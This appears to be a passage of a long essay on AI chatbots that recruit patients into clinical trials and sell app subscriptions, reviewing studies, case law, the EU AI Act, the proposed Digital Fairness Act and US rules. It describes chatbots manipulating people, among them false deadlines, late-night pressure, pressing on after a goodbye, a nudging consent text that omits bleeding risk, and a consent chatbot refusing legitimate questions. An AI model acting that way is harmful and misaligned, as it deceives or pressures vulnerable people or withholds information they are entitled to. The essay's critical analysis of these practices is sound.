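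The chatbot refused 97 of the 100 questions it was supposed to refuse but answered only 25 of the 36 legitimate ones. A general-purpose model with the consent form in its instructions refused 90 and answered all 36. Most of the difference in helpfulness came from a filter that blocked questions before they reached the chatbot. Without the filter, the chatbot answered 31 of the legitimate questions and refused 94 of the others.

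A committee could set a standard in these terms, and choose a stricter one for a risky trial. Giorgi and colleagues suggest something like this, because their study involved little risk. But in the cancer trial, a chatbot that refuses too many questions is dangerous too. If it won't say how many days a patient will spend in the hospital, he has to ask a person or decide without knowing. The test involved no patients and measured only how the chatbot responded to questions, so it can't show what a chatbot would bring up on its own, or how it would treat someone who had already said no.

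To test that, the hospital could have software pose as pairs of patients who differ in one respect, such as whether they ask about the trial at noon or midnight, or whether they mention a bereavement. If the chatbot invites the bereaved patient sooner, or tells her less about the trial's burdens, the committee will have found a difference in treatment that neither conversation would show alone.

### What 300 conversations can show

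Once the chatbot is talking to real patients, the committee can read a random sample of transcripts. Suppose it reads 300 and finds no violations of its rules. If the true rate of violations were 1%, the chance of finding none would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

So the committee can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. At that limit, 100,000 chatbot conversations would include about 1,000 violations. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the committee would have to read about 3,000 transcripts and find no violations.

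This assumes that reviewers recognize every violation they read. If they miss half, the rate could be as high as 2%. They will probably miss more than half of some kinds of violation, because a transcript that mentions the scans but leaves out the hospital days looks ordinary.

Random samples are especially poor at finding harm to a small group. Suppose 2% of patients are unusually easy to pressure, and the chatbot pressures one in ten of them. That is 200 violations in 100,000 conversations. A random sample of 300 conversations would contain none of them about 55% of the time, and the chatbot would pass.

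The committee can find violations more easily by choosing which conversations to sample. If all 200 violations happened among the 5,000 conversations held after midnight, 300 random transcripts from those hours would almost certainly include several. The committee doesn't know in advance that midnight is the problem, but it can make reasonable guesses and take extra samples from late-night conversations, from patients who refused at first and from patients who enrolled and soon withdrew. Another AI system could screen all 100,000 conversations and pass the suspicious ones to people, though the committee would then have to find out what that system misses.

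A sample also describes only the version of the chatbot that produced it. If the hospital freezes the chatbot, its messages will still vary from patient to patient, but the test results and the 300 transcripts will stay relevant as long as the hospital's patients don't change much. If the chatbot learns from enrollment every week, the committee would need a new sample each week, or 15,600 transcripts a year. At five minutes each, reading them would take 1,300 hours. Most hospitals would find it easier to freeze the chatbot and ask for approval a few times a year, when they have a new version to test.

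## Should AI be allowed to persuade people to join clinical trials?

Tests and transcripts can show an ethics committee how a frozen chatbot behaves, but the committee still has to decide how much persuasion to allow. *Use of AI as a Research Recruitment Tool* (Rentzepis, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) examines AI in five areas of recruitment and finds that formal regulatory guidance is limited. It offers recommendations to the researchers, sponsors, regulators and committees who develop or evaluate these tools. Others have asked whether AI should try to persuade patients at all.

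### Banning persuasive AI

In *AI's Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use* (2023), the law professor Jennifer Bard called for a US ban on persuasive AI in research on people. Ethics committees protect participants partly by approving everything researchers plan to show them, and Bard argues that committees can't do this when AI adapts its material to each person. Bard imagines an avatar asking for consent that could look and sound like a prominent scientist for one patient and a movie star for another, or imitate a patient's own way of speaking. Researchers couldn't do this in person, so Bard thinks they shouldn't be able to do it through software. Even the avatar's programmers might be unable to explain why a patient agreed.

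Bard thinks the danger is greatest in drug trials, because companies can make large profits from an approved drug and often struggle to recruit enough patients. Sponsors also face pressure to enroll more Black patients, and some firms already advertise AI to help them do so. But many Black patients may stay away because they have experienced discrimination in health care and reasonably distrust it. Software that overcame their reluctance would influence the same population that the Tuskegee study exploited.

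Bard is right that a committee can't approve every message in advance. But a committee can detect influence without knowing how the software produces it. The cancer hospital did this by comparing two true messages on random groups of patients. Such a test could still miss an effect on a few susceptible people, and the hospital has to be willing to run it.

A ban could also deprive patients of good explanations. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (2026), a systematic review, describes a randomized trial in which some patients could ask GPT-3 about a heart procedure. They understood its risks better than patients who went through the usual consent process with a physician, and were about as satisfied. These patients were consenting to treatment, not research, but a chatbot could explain a clinical trial's risks in the same way. Any good explanation will change some decisions,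 so a ban on all AI that influences people would be too broad.

Patients can also get AI advice outside the hospital. Jackson (2026), in *When A Clinical Trial Surfaces In An AI Chat, What Happens Next?*, points out that they can ask a general chatbot whether a trial is risky or better than their current treatment. Jackson advises companies on recruitment and wants them to write trial descriptions that stay clear when a chatbot summarizes them. If the hospital had no chatbot of its own, its patients would depend on systems that its committee can't inspect.

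A narrower ban would avoid most of these problems. It could forbid hospitals from rewarding a chatbot for enrollment, giving it the face or voice of someone the patient admires, or letting it tailor its appeals to the patient's emotions. The chatbot could still explain side effects in plain language.

### Neutrality as the default

Rudra and four colleagues in Germany want AI to communicate neutrally by default. TU Braunschweig's *Can AI keep informed consent neutral?* (2026) describes their case study, in which they asked ChatGPT-5 to write three consent texts for a first-in-human cancer trial: a standard text, a strictly neutral one and one that subtly nudged patients toward enrolling.

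The nudging text emphasized the close monitoring patients would receive and the value of contributing to science. It left out serious risks, including bleeding and QT prolongation, an electrical change in the heart that can lead to a dangerous rhythm. The standard and neutral texts mentioned both of these risks.

The text doesn't tell patients that the drug can cause bleeding, a fact that could settle their decision. A committee should reject it for that reason alone, whatever its tone. TU Braunschweig understates the problem by presenting this as an example of how much can change "without changing a single fact".

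Three texts from one model can show that a request for a nudge may produce a dangerous omission, but not how often this happens. A single nudging text could omit the bleeding risk even if ChatGPT-5 left it out of only one in every 20. A hospital could estimate the rate by generating several hundred texts from each prompt and counting the missing risks. The researchers also analyzed the texts, not patients' decisions, so the study doesn't show that the nudging version would enroll more people.

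The standard text is mildly reassuring because ChatGPT-5 disclosed these risks when nobody had asked it to encourage enrollment. Rudra and colleagues would therefore prohibit prompts that frame a trial to attract recruits, and have committees document the prompts and outputs. They also want independent scrutiny of any tuning of the model. This scrutiny is especially important for a chatbot that learns from sign-ups.

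No text about a trial can be neutral if neutrality means having no effect on whether patients join, because patients can't join a trial they have never heard of. *Nudges complexity and private information factor into informed consents evolution* (2022), from ACRP, an association of clinical research professionals, quotes the argument that providing no information and leaving people out by default could harm medical science. That is a reason to tell people about trials but not to press them to join, since researchers need a patient's consent to expose her to a new drug but not to leave her alone.

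Neutrality makes more sense as a standard for writing and checking a text. The hospital could show a draft to two reviewers, one who hopes patients will join and one who hopes they won't, and revise it until both consider it fair. The text would have to present every serious risk about as prominently as the possible benefits. It would be fine if the text then raised enrollment by correcting an exaggerated fear or lowered it by correcting an exaggerated hope.

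Some patients want more than a fair description of the trial. *Understanding the perspectives of recruiters is key to improving randomised controlled trial* (2022), a review of interviews and other qualitative research, quotes an oncologist who makes recommendations because patients "need guidance". Giorgi and colleagues designed their consent chatbot not to give guidance. A patient who asks such a chatbot whether to join should be able to discuss the decision with a person, because the patient may otherwise ask another chatbot.

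### As persuasive as a person, but no more

In *Augmenting research consent*, Allen, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) think researchers can use AI for consent if it does at least as well as people. It doesn't have to be perfect, since people also make mistakes and have biases. They compare five ways to use it.

| Role of the AI | What people still provide | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Supplement to the usual process | The information sheet and the conversation | Patients still have to arrange a meeting with a researcher |
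| Replacement for the information sheet | The conversation | Committees normally have to approve the written text in advance |
| Replacement for the conversation | The information sheet | AI may miss nonverbal signs of confusion or reluctance |
| Replacement for both | Some oversight at most | Errors may go unnoticed, and the public may not accept it |
| Hybrid | A first conversation, then whatever the patient chooses | It makes the most work for researchers and committees |

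They recommend the hybrid, in which a researcher first talks to the patient in person and the patient then chooses the usual consent process, the AI or both. After answering the patient's questions, the AI writes a personal information sheet that includes any required facts that didn't come up. It also sends the researcher a report that flags signs of hesitation. The committee approves the basic script in advance and later checks a random sample of conversations.

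This arrangement would catch some of the omissions that worry Rudra and colleagues. If the cancer chatbot never mentioned the two hospital days a week, the information sheet would still list them, though it would be better to show the patient such facts before the chat starts.

Allen and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that AI should be "no more or less persuasive" than the people who seek consent. They think the hospital could control persuasiveness more easily with AI than with staff, because it can adjust the software and read the transcripts.

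The rule is only as good as the human conversations it is based on. Stephen, Matuluko and colleagues (2025), in *Shared decision-making and behaviour change collide*, analyzed 53 recordings of staff discussing three trials with patients. They looked for 93 known techniques for changing behavior and found 21. That number may overstate the pressure on patients, because the most common techniques consisted of telling them about the consequences of taking part, which staff have to do anyway. Another technique, "prompts and cues", often meant handing over the consent form.

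More worrying, the staff explored patients' preferences in only 17 of the 53 conversations and made almost no effort to take them into account. They averaged 27.7 on a 100-point scale of how well they involved patients in the decision. A chatbot could match them by explaining the trial and rarely asking what the patient wanted.

It is also unclear how to measure whether a chatbot is as persuasive as a person. If a chatbot corrects a misunderstanding that nurses usually miss, it may enroll more people with less pressure. It could also enroll the same number as a nurse by persuading the wrong patients. The committee would do better to compare methods and forbid any that it wouldn't allow a nurse to use. This rule would exclude Bard's movie-star avatar, regardless of how many people it enrolled.

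AI might even reduce some kinds of pressure. Giorgi and colleagues suggest that it could help people who defer to authority or want to seem like model participants. A patient may find it easier to say no to software than to the doctor who treats her. But in the companion-app experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, many people were polite to a chatbot that urged them to stay, so a hospital should test whether patients find software easier to refuse before relying on that.

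### Persuasion that researchers disclose

Recruiters used psychological techniques before they had chatbots. Recruiters for one trial of ways to help pregnant women quit smoking advertised on Facebook that over 2,000 "future moms" had already visited the trial's website, because people tend to do what others do. The website then warned women that they might miss out on eight free counseling sessions if they didn't enroll, because people generally dislike losing something more than they like gaining it. Enrollment nearly tripled with these messages and similar techniques, but the experiment wasn't fully randomized, so other differences may have contributed.

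In *Changing patient preferences toward better trial recruitment*, Al, Hey and colleagues (2023) use this trial to argue that such influences can be acceptable. They think valid consent can't require people to decide by deliberation alone, because nobody does. They propose a "daily-life standard", under which an influence is presumably acceptable if it is routine and uncontroversial in other parts of people's lives. Vulnerable participants may need more protection. Researchers would have to identify the techniques they use, disclose them to the committee and study how participants feel about the experience afterwards.

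Merz replied that the proposal assumes joining is the right choice. If committees instead assumed that people need protection from research, they should encourage techniques that talk people out of joining. Merz accepts neither assumption and wants researchers to help people decide by their own values, whether or not this increases enrollment. About 30% of people refuse to join studies, and Merz worries more when hardly anyone refuses.

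The assumption that people should join is more reasonable for some trials than for others. Free help to quit smoking is probably good for most pregnant women who smoke. Patients in a first-in-human cancer trial have much less reason to expect a benefit. Even if Al and colleagues are right about the smoking advertisements, a hospital can't use the same argument to justify persuading cancer patients to join such a trial.

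The daily-life standard also becomes less protective as commercial persuasion becomes more sophisticated. If companies used adaptive persuasion so routinely that people stopped objecting to it, hospitals could claim that it met the standard too, and research ethics would then depend on commercial practice.

Disclosure is difficult for a different reason. A hospital whose software learns from enrollment can't tell a committee in advance which techniques the software will discover, whereas the smoking researchers could have named the two biases their messages used. Al and colleagues admit that researchers and committees aren't yet well equipped to identify these influences even in ordinary recruitment.

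They would treat regret as a warning sign here too. Researchers should ask about it, but a patient may regret joining simply because the drug didn't work, or have no regrets because she never learned how the software influenced her. It would be more useful to explain the recruitment method to participants and ask whether they object.

### What failed recruitment costs

Al and colleagues are trying to solve the serious problem of trials recruiting too few people. They cite a review of 151 British trials published between 2004 and 2016, of which 56 recruited less than 80% of their target. In their own analysis of the US trial registry, recruitment problems accounted for 39% of trials terminated between 2015 and 2017. If a trial needs 100 people and closes after 60 have taken the drug, those 60 may have accepted the risks without giving doctors a reliable answer.

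But the next patient has no duty to join for the sake of the first 60. The researchers are responsible for giving those 60 a trial with a realistic chance of finishing, so before starting it they should find out whether enough people will join. They should also consider why people refuse. If most refuse because of the two hospital days a week, the hospital could move some tests closer to patients' homes. Using software to persuade patients to join despite that objection leaves the burden in place and hides a fault in the trial.

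Persuasion may also recruit people who don't stay. Suppose plain invitations bring in 10 patients a month and one drops out, while persuasive messages bring in 14 and five drop out. Nine patients complete the trial either way, but the persuasive messages expose four more people to the drug each month. The extra dropouts could also make the results less reliable.

AI can help trials recruit patients without persuading them. "Effect of a Clinical Trial Alert System on Physician Participation in Trial Recruitment" describes an electronic system that alerted doctors when one of their patients was eligible for a trial. Doctors made ten times as many referrals, and enrollment doubled. A referral can seem like a recommendation, so this still involves some influence, but much of the gain may have come from telling suitable patients about a trial they would otherwise have missed.

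If a trial still can't recruit enough people honestly, it may have to close. That can be a loss to future patients, and a committee should take it seriously when deciding whether to allow a livelier advertisement or another reminder. But the trial shouldn't fill its remaining places with people who joined because a chatbot hid a risk or kept pressing them until they agreed.

### Does respecting people's choices reduce enrollment?

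Hospitals might be able to recruit patients while still respecting them. In *I Respect Whatever Decision You Make!*, Kirkpatrick, Hu and colleagues showed 606 people short videos about clinical trials. Viewers felt less resistance and were more willing to take part when the videos supported their freedom to decide. These videos also improved attitudes toward trials, especially when they included a past participant's story instead of general information.

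The experiment measured intentions, and people may be more willing to say they would join a trial than to actually join. Other sources disagree about whether a less persuasive approach would reduce recruitment. *Ethical Issues in Social Media Recruitment for Clinical Studies* (2022) warns that simply providing information might recruit fewer people than other nudges. *Exploring treatment preferences facilitated recruitment to randomized controlled trials* (2011), which examined 93 people's recruitment appointments, suggests that discussing patients' preferences and giving them relevant information could improve both consent and participation.

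Encouragement from AI doesn't necessarily help. In *Evaluating AI-Mediated Health Communication via Large Language Model–Based Frequently Asked Questions Rewriting*, Chuan (2026) prompted GPT-4o to give brief, empathetic answers to 11 common questions about clinical trials and to encourage participation by "providing positive evidence". Another 11 answers came from the websites of hospitals and health organizations, and 440 Americans read one set or the other. The AI's answers were much easier to read and more positive in tone.

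Of those who read the AI's answers, 16% changed from "no" or "don't know" to being willing to join a trial, compared with 18% of those who read the ordinary answers. More people in the AI group had been willing from the start, so fewer could change. Among those who weren't already willing, the share who changed was nearly the same in both groups, at about 37% with the AI's answers and 36% with the ordinary ones.

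The AI's answers improved attitudes more among Black participants, people aged 65 or over, and people who were more afraid of a treatment's unknown effects. Chuan considers this promising because trials often have too few older and Black participants. The evidence for older people is weak, since only 21 participants were 65 or over.

The result for fearful people could also be a warning, like the pattern Halpern and colleagues looked for when they tested payments. An AI answer that corrects a mistaken fear helps the patient. But fear of unknown effects is reasonable in a first-in-human trial, and an answer that calms it without adding information may leave the patient with a less accurate view of the risks.

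Respectful language can also become a sales technique. A chatbot that learns from sign-ups may tell every patient "it's completely up to you" because patients who hear it agree more often. The hospital can keep the sentence if it means it, which requires the chatbot to accept a refusal and stop asking. The sentence is misleading if a patient who says no gets another invitation the following week.

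### Inviting people and asking for consent

It is more acceptable for a hospital to persuade someone to learn about a trial than to join it. Reading a page or talking to a nurse takes a little time, and she can still refuse once she knows more. The smoking trial's Facebook advertisement encouraged women to visit a website, while its warning about missing free counseling pushed them to enroll. The advertisement is easier to defend, provided the number of visitors it cited was true.

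The difference matters only if patients can decide afresh after accepting the invitation. The FDA is right to treat recruitment as the start of consent, because an invitation that creates false hope can affect how a patient understands everything they hear later. The cancer hospital could use a striking picture or a friendly opening to get a patient's attention, but not to make the drug seem safer or more promising than it is. It also shouldn't keep inviting someone who has said no.

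Doctors face a similar problem when they invite their own patients to join a trial. Al and colleagues cite a survey about a breast cancer prevention trial. Women whose doctors advised them to join were 13 times as likely to do so as women whose doctors advised against it. The doctors may have advised different kinds of patients differently, but many patients clearly take such advice seriously. *Physician Recruitment of Patients to Non-Therapeutic Oncology Clinical Trials* (2013) suggests that a doctor can mention a study and then refer the patient to the research team or a patient advocate.

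A hospital could divide the work of its AI in the same way. One chatbot would invite patients to find out about trials, within limits set by the committee. A separate one, not rewarded for enrollments, would explain the trial neutrally, and a person would discuss the decision and ask for consent. The hospital shouldn't pass on a record of which appeals made the patient respond. But if he has told the first chatbot that he is worried about spending two days a week in the hospital, he may want the person asking for his consent to know, so they can discuss it before he decides.

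## What does the law forbid in commercial sign-ups, and should the research standard apply to them?

No law makes the fitness company separate inviting people from asking for their consent, so one chatbot can greet a visitor, describe the app, choose when to ask her to sign up and take her card number. Commercial law does set some limits, though. The oldest is the rule against undue influence, which courts were using to undo agreements long before research ethics adopted the term.

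### The old law of undue influence

In private law, undue influence is a reason for a court to cancel a contract, gift or will. Many cases involve a relationship of trust, such as between lawyer and client. In the English case *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood, vowed obedience and given its head most of her property. The court presumed undue influence without proof of any particular pressure, because of the relationship and because she had no independent advice. She still lost, because she had waited too long to ask for the property back.

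Strangers can exert undue influence too. The best-known American account is Judge Fleming's opinion for a California appeals court in *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966). Police had arrested Donald Odorizzi, a schoolteacher, on charges of homosexual activity, which a court later dismissed. By his account, he had gone 40 hours without sleep when the school superintendent and the principal came to his apartment. He signed a resignation after they told him that they wanted to help him, that there was no time to see a lawyer, and that the district would dismiss him and publicize the arrest if he didn't resign at once.

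The court held that this wasn't duress, because the officials had a legal right to start dismissal proceedings, and that Odorizzi hadn't made out a case of fraud. But if his account was true, he might be able to undo the resignation for undue influence, which Fleming described as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". It usually involves excessive pressure on someone who is less able than usual to resist, and exhaustion or grief can be enough to weaken a person's resistance. The opinion lists seven signs of "overpersuasion", several of which usually occur together.

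| Sign | What a sales chatbot could do |
|---|---|
| An unusual or inappropriate time | Write at one in the morning |
| An unusual place | Ask for a card number while the customer is in a hospital waiting room |
| Insisting on finishing at once | Answer "I'll think about it" by asking for a decision now |
| Stressing the bad consequences of delay | Warn that she will regret missing out |
| Several persuaders against one person | Follow the chat with emails from an invented coach and an invented member |
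| No adviser on the person's side | Talk to her alone |
| Saying there is no time to consult anyone | Show a ten-minute countdown |

Some of these signs mean less online, where almost everyone shops without an adviser and no place is unusual for using a phone. But a chatbot that gives a tired customer a false deadline at one in the morning, and won't let her think about it, shows at least four of the seven signs.

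Two older cases in the opinion closely resemble the examples of the widow and the late-night discount. In *Moore v. Moore*, relatives persuaded a pregnant widow to sign over her share of her husband's estate a day or two after his funeral. The business could have waited for weeks, and nobody explained the hurry, so the court inferred that the relatives had chosen the time because she was weak. In *Fyan v. McNutt*, a real estate broker arrived at a woman's house at one in the morning with four other people and an agreement to pay him commission. He told her the deal would collapse unless she signed immediately, and the court held the agreement invalid.

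The reasoning in *Moore* could be a problem for a company that lets software choose when to make offers. If a judge asked why a customer got her offer at one in the morning, the company's records would show that people like her are most likely to agree then.

In *Weger v. Rocha*, an injured woman in a hospital signed away her legal claims to end a two-hour conversation with an agent. A chatbot can often detect when someone wants to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found goodbyes in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets of real chatbot conversations, with higher rates in longer ones. A company that keeps selling after a goodbye would find it hard to claim it didn't know the customer wanted to stop.

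However, the doctrine doesn't cover ordinary selling. Fleming gave the example of a woman who buys a dress on impulse after a saleswoman has "used all her wiles". She is bound by the purchase even if her best friend later tells her the dress is unfashionable. Few courts had rescued people from persuaders who told the truth. The remedy also suits disputes over teachers' jobs and widows' estates better than disputes over a fitness app. A customer would have to sue over $15 a month, and she probably wouldn't know why the offer had reached her when it did.

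### What the European Union forbids

Two bans in the EU's AI Act, which have applied since February 2025, concern manipulation. A system breaks the one in Article 5(1)(a) only if it meets three conditions. It must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must materially distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. And this must cause someone significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

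The false deadline is a deceptive technique, and it changes what some visitors decide. The company can't defend itself by saying nobody meant to distort those decisions, because the article covers systems that have that effect as well as systems that have that objective. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also recognize that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it.

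The company probably doesn't cause enough harm for the ban to apply. Under the guidelines, financial harm counts, and regulators should consider how severe it is, how many people it affects, how it accumulates and whether it can be reversed. Losing $15 a month until you cancel is a mild and mostly avoidable harm. A regulator could reply that Article 5(1)(a) also covers harm to a group, and that the losses of a million customers add up. But regulators would probably use this ban against something worse before they used it against a fitness app.

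Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even if they use no manipulative technique. The ban again applies only if they materially distort behavior and significant harm is likely. One example in the guidelines is using AI to advertise predatory financial products to people in poor neighborhoods who are in dire financial trouble. Under the guidelines, temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count, but loneliness does not, since anybody can be lonely. Most of the fitness company's sleepless visitors would fall outside this ban too, even if their losses were large.

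The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is more useful against the fitness company because it doesn't require significant harm. Its blacklist bans falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time in order to rush people into a decision. The false deadline is therefore illegal regardless of who wrote it or how much customers lost.

A truthful message sent at one in the morning is harder to judge. The directive defines undue influence as exploiting "a position of power" to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. A website that anyone can close has little power in the ordinary sense. But in its 2021 guidance on the directive, the Commission suggested that using information about particular consumers' vulnerabilities could be undue influence, so knowing when a customer gives in may count as power over her.

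The company's knowledge also matters when authorities decide whether a practice is aggressive. They consider whether the trader exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgment, "of which the trader is aware". The fitness company's software responds to patterns of clicks, and nobody at the company knows which visitors are grieving. The company is therefore safer under this provision if it investigates less.

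Article 25 of the Digital Services Act of 2022 bans online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. The ban excludes practices that the directive or EU data protection law already covers. A company selling its own app on its own website isn't a platform, so the ban doesn't apply to the fitness chatbot.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

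On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed to close that gap. Its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The proposal keeps the substance of the old rules, which the Commission says were designed before personalization and digital subscriptions. Article 10 would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces to every trader with an interface (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

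The proposal would also ban ten manipulative designs in all circumstances, including repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A chatbot that keeps returning to the offer after a visitor declines might be making such attempts. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that customers would be able to cancel online in a few clicks and reach a human, and that companies could face fines of up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

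Article 20 would probably matter most for the fitness company. The company would have to remind customers before a free trial became a paid subscription, and customers would have to actively accept the change, so nobody could lose $180 by forgetting to cancel. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *EU proposal would require consent* that such a business would need to track how many customers confirm the paid plan.

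This would give the company a much better measure of success than sign-ups, but it would also give the software something new to optimize. The chatbot could learn which reminder gets the most confirmations and what time to send it. Article 20 works well only if the general ban on manipulation also covers the reminder.

The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act goes some way toward recognizing that anyone can be temporarily vulnerable. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome its recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. But those circumstances must be grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment, so being recently widowed would probably qualify, while three nights of bad sleep might not. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues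 in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that exhaustion or loneliness can also change how people respond to commercial pressure. She thinks the proposal still leaves people to do too much to protect themselves.

The proposal's rules on personalization are narrower. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included a ban on personalized advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising omits it. Article 13 does ban personalized prices that are reasonably likely to harm a vulnerable consumer, which could cover a discount held back until a consumer is tired. But the ban applies only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is vulnerable, and the trader has no duty to collect more data to find out, so companies again benefit from not checking.

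The Parliament and the Council haven't yet taken positions, and the act would apply only 12 months after it entered into force. Until then, EU customers rely partly on the 14 days they usually have to withdraw from an online contract. In a 2023 case about the tutoring service Sofatutor, the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer gets this right only once, when the free trial begins, if the company has clearly told her she will have to pay afterwards. In a 30-day trial, the right therefore expires more than two weeks before the first charge.

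### What the United States forbids

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The false deadline is deceptive under this test. If a company aims a message at a particular group, such as people who are terminally ill, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

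The ban on unfair practices can apply to true messages. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In its 1980 statement on unfairness, the FTC mentioned "undue influence over highly susceptible classes of purchasers" and gave the example of selling fraudulent cures to cancer patients. It also said that a small harm to many people can be substantial.

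That makes the fitness company's total losses relevant, but the company would still have a good defense under the second condition. A visitor who gets a truthful offer at one in the morning can close the window, and she can cancel the next day. The FTC would have to show that the timing made refusing unreasonably difficult. It might do so if the company's records showed that the same people usually refused at noon and that many of them later canceled.

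The experiment by Zac and Gal illustrates how much influence can escape both tests. They gave 265 people 15 euros to buy a piece of clothing on Amazon and let them keep what they didn't spend. Shoppers using a chatbot instructed to steer them toward more expensive products spent over a euro more on average than those using ordinary search, and the products had no better ratings. One chatbot suggested a slightly pricier black T-shirt because it "could make a difference in comfort and style". That claim is hard to call false, and the buyer could easily have ignored it.

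Subscriptions have their own statute, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010, which covers negative option billing. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) defines this as treating a customer's silence as consent to be charged. A free trial that turns into a paid subscription is a typical example. The seller must clearly disclose all the important terms before taking payment details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging her, and give her a simple way to stop the charges.

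The fitness chatbot can satisfy ROSCA by stating the price and the first charge date before it asks for a card, getting a clear yes, and offering a cancel button. ROSCA doesn't limit how the chatbot persuades the customer to agree. Unlike the EU's proposed Article 20, it lets the company charge a customer who agreed a month ago and has since forgotten.

### The Amazon case and the missing rule

Breaking ROSCA can still be expensive. The FTC accused Amazon of enrolling people in Prime, its subscription service, without their consent and making it hard to cancel. Just before the trial, a federal judge ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by taking customers' payment details before disclosing the terms. Amazon then agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement, including $1.5 billion for refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement was announced on September 25, 2025. Lake reports in *Amazon is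 cutting checks to millions of customers* that a revised order later raised the maximum refund from $51 to $200 and made the remaining payments automatic. In September 2026, the FTC (2026) announced additional payments.

The first automatic refunds went to people who had joined through the disputed pages and had hardly used Prime's benefits. Checking for low use is a sensible way to find people who may not have wanted a subscription, because it doesn't depend on them complaining or canceling. The fitness company could do the same with its own customers, since it knows who has never opened the app.

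The FTC was able to build its case against Amazon on pages that many customers saw in much the same form. If a chatbot persuades each customer differently, no single screenshot would show the pattern, so investigators will need the transcripts, the reward used in training and the data that determined who got which message.

In 2024, the FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule to go further than ROSCA. It would have required sellers to get customers' clear agreement to recurring charges and make canceling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, before it had fully taken effect, because the FTC had skipped a required analysis of the rule's economic impact. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* explains that the decision revived a 1973 rule, which covers only plans where a seller announces each shipment and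 sends it unless the customer refuses.

The FTC started again on March 11, 2026, but it published questions rather than a draft rule, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026). One question was whether a new rule is needed at all. Comments closed in April, and in early December no federal click-to-cancel rule was in force. Some local governments have acted on their own. Since October 1, New York City has required that canceling be as easy as signing up, according to Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett's *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1* (2026). Such rules help customers who regret signing up, but they don't stop a chatbot from pressuring people to sign up.

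### The case for the research standard

All these laws forbid certain conduct and leave regulators to discover violations. Medical researchers, however, must show a committee how they will minimize undue influence before they approach anyone. There are good reasons to want a similar review for adaptive selling.

The seller knows much more than the visitor. The company has records of thousands of other conversations and what made those people agree, while the visitor has only this one. In a policy brief on the EU proposal, the DSA Observatory (2026) urged lawmakers to acknowledge this structural imbalance. Fleming described undue influence as a kind of mismatch between two people, and a similar mismatch exists in every conversation the chatbot has.

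Companies also experiment on people who never agreed to take part. In 2012, Facebook changed what almost 700,000 people saw in their news feeds to find out whether emotions spread between users. When the results appeared in a scientific journal in 2014, its editors expressed concern about the lack of consent, but noted that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow the Common Rule. The fitness company does something similar whenever it tests a new message.

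But testing isn't always the problem. Michelle Meyer and her colleagues found in 2019 that people often object to an experiment comparing two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. If both of the company's messages are honest, a visitor loses nothing by being assigned one at random. If one is a false deadline, showing it to every visitor would be worse than testing it on some of them. A visitor who sees the false deadline can object to the lie whether or not the company was running an experiment.

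The best argument for the stricter research standard is that adaptive software can find people who give in easily to pressure. Under EU law, a company faces less legal risk if it doesn't know who those people are, while a research committee would expect it to look for them and add safeguards. A company that can learn which visitors respond to pressure can also check whether its sales depend on them, and the law shouldn't put it at greater risk for doing so.

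### Why commerce is different

Fitness customers, unlike research volunteers, aren't taking risks for other people's benefit, and they can usually judge better than any committee whether an app is worth $15. They also know the company is using its chatbot to sell them something, so they have more reason to be on guard than patients talking to their own hospital.

Approving messages in advance would also be slow and expensive. More than 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns on ChatGPT. If each tried ten new messages a week, and a reviewer spent five minutes on each message, the reviews would take about 83,000 hours a week. That is full-time work for roughly 2,100 people for one company's advertising service, and it doesn't include anything a chatbot writes during a conversation. Large companies could wait for approval more easily than small ones, so the rule might protect them from competition.

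In the United States, it would probably be unconstitutional as well. The government can ban misleading advertising, but it needs a strong justification for restricting truthful advertising. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from tailoring their sales pitches to doctors based on records of what each doctor prescribed. Vermont had argued that the records made the pitches too influential. The Court wrote that the government cannot lawfully silence speech out of fear that it might persuade.

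That decision is a serious obstacle to any ban on truthful tailored messages. It is less of an obstacle to rules about the sale itself, such as making a company wait before charging customers or refund those who change their minds, because these rules don't restrict what the company may say.

Research rules also vary in strictness. They exempt some low-risk studies from full review, and let committees waive consent for others if the risk is minimal and other conditions are met. A comparison of two honest messages for a $15 app might face few requirements even if the Common Rule applied to it. Anyone who wants commerce to follow the research standard should therefore want the strictness to depend on the risk.

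### Duties that rise with the stakes

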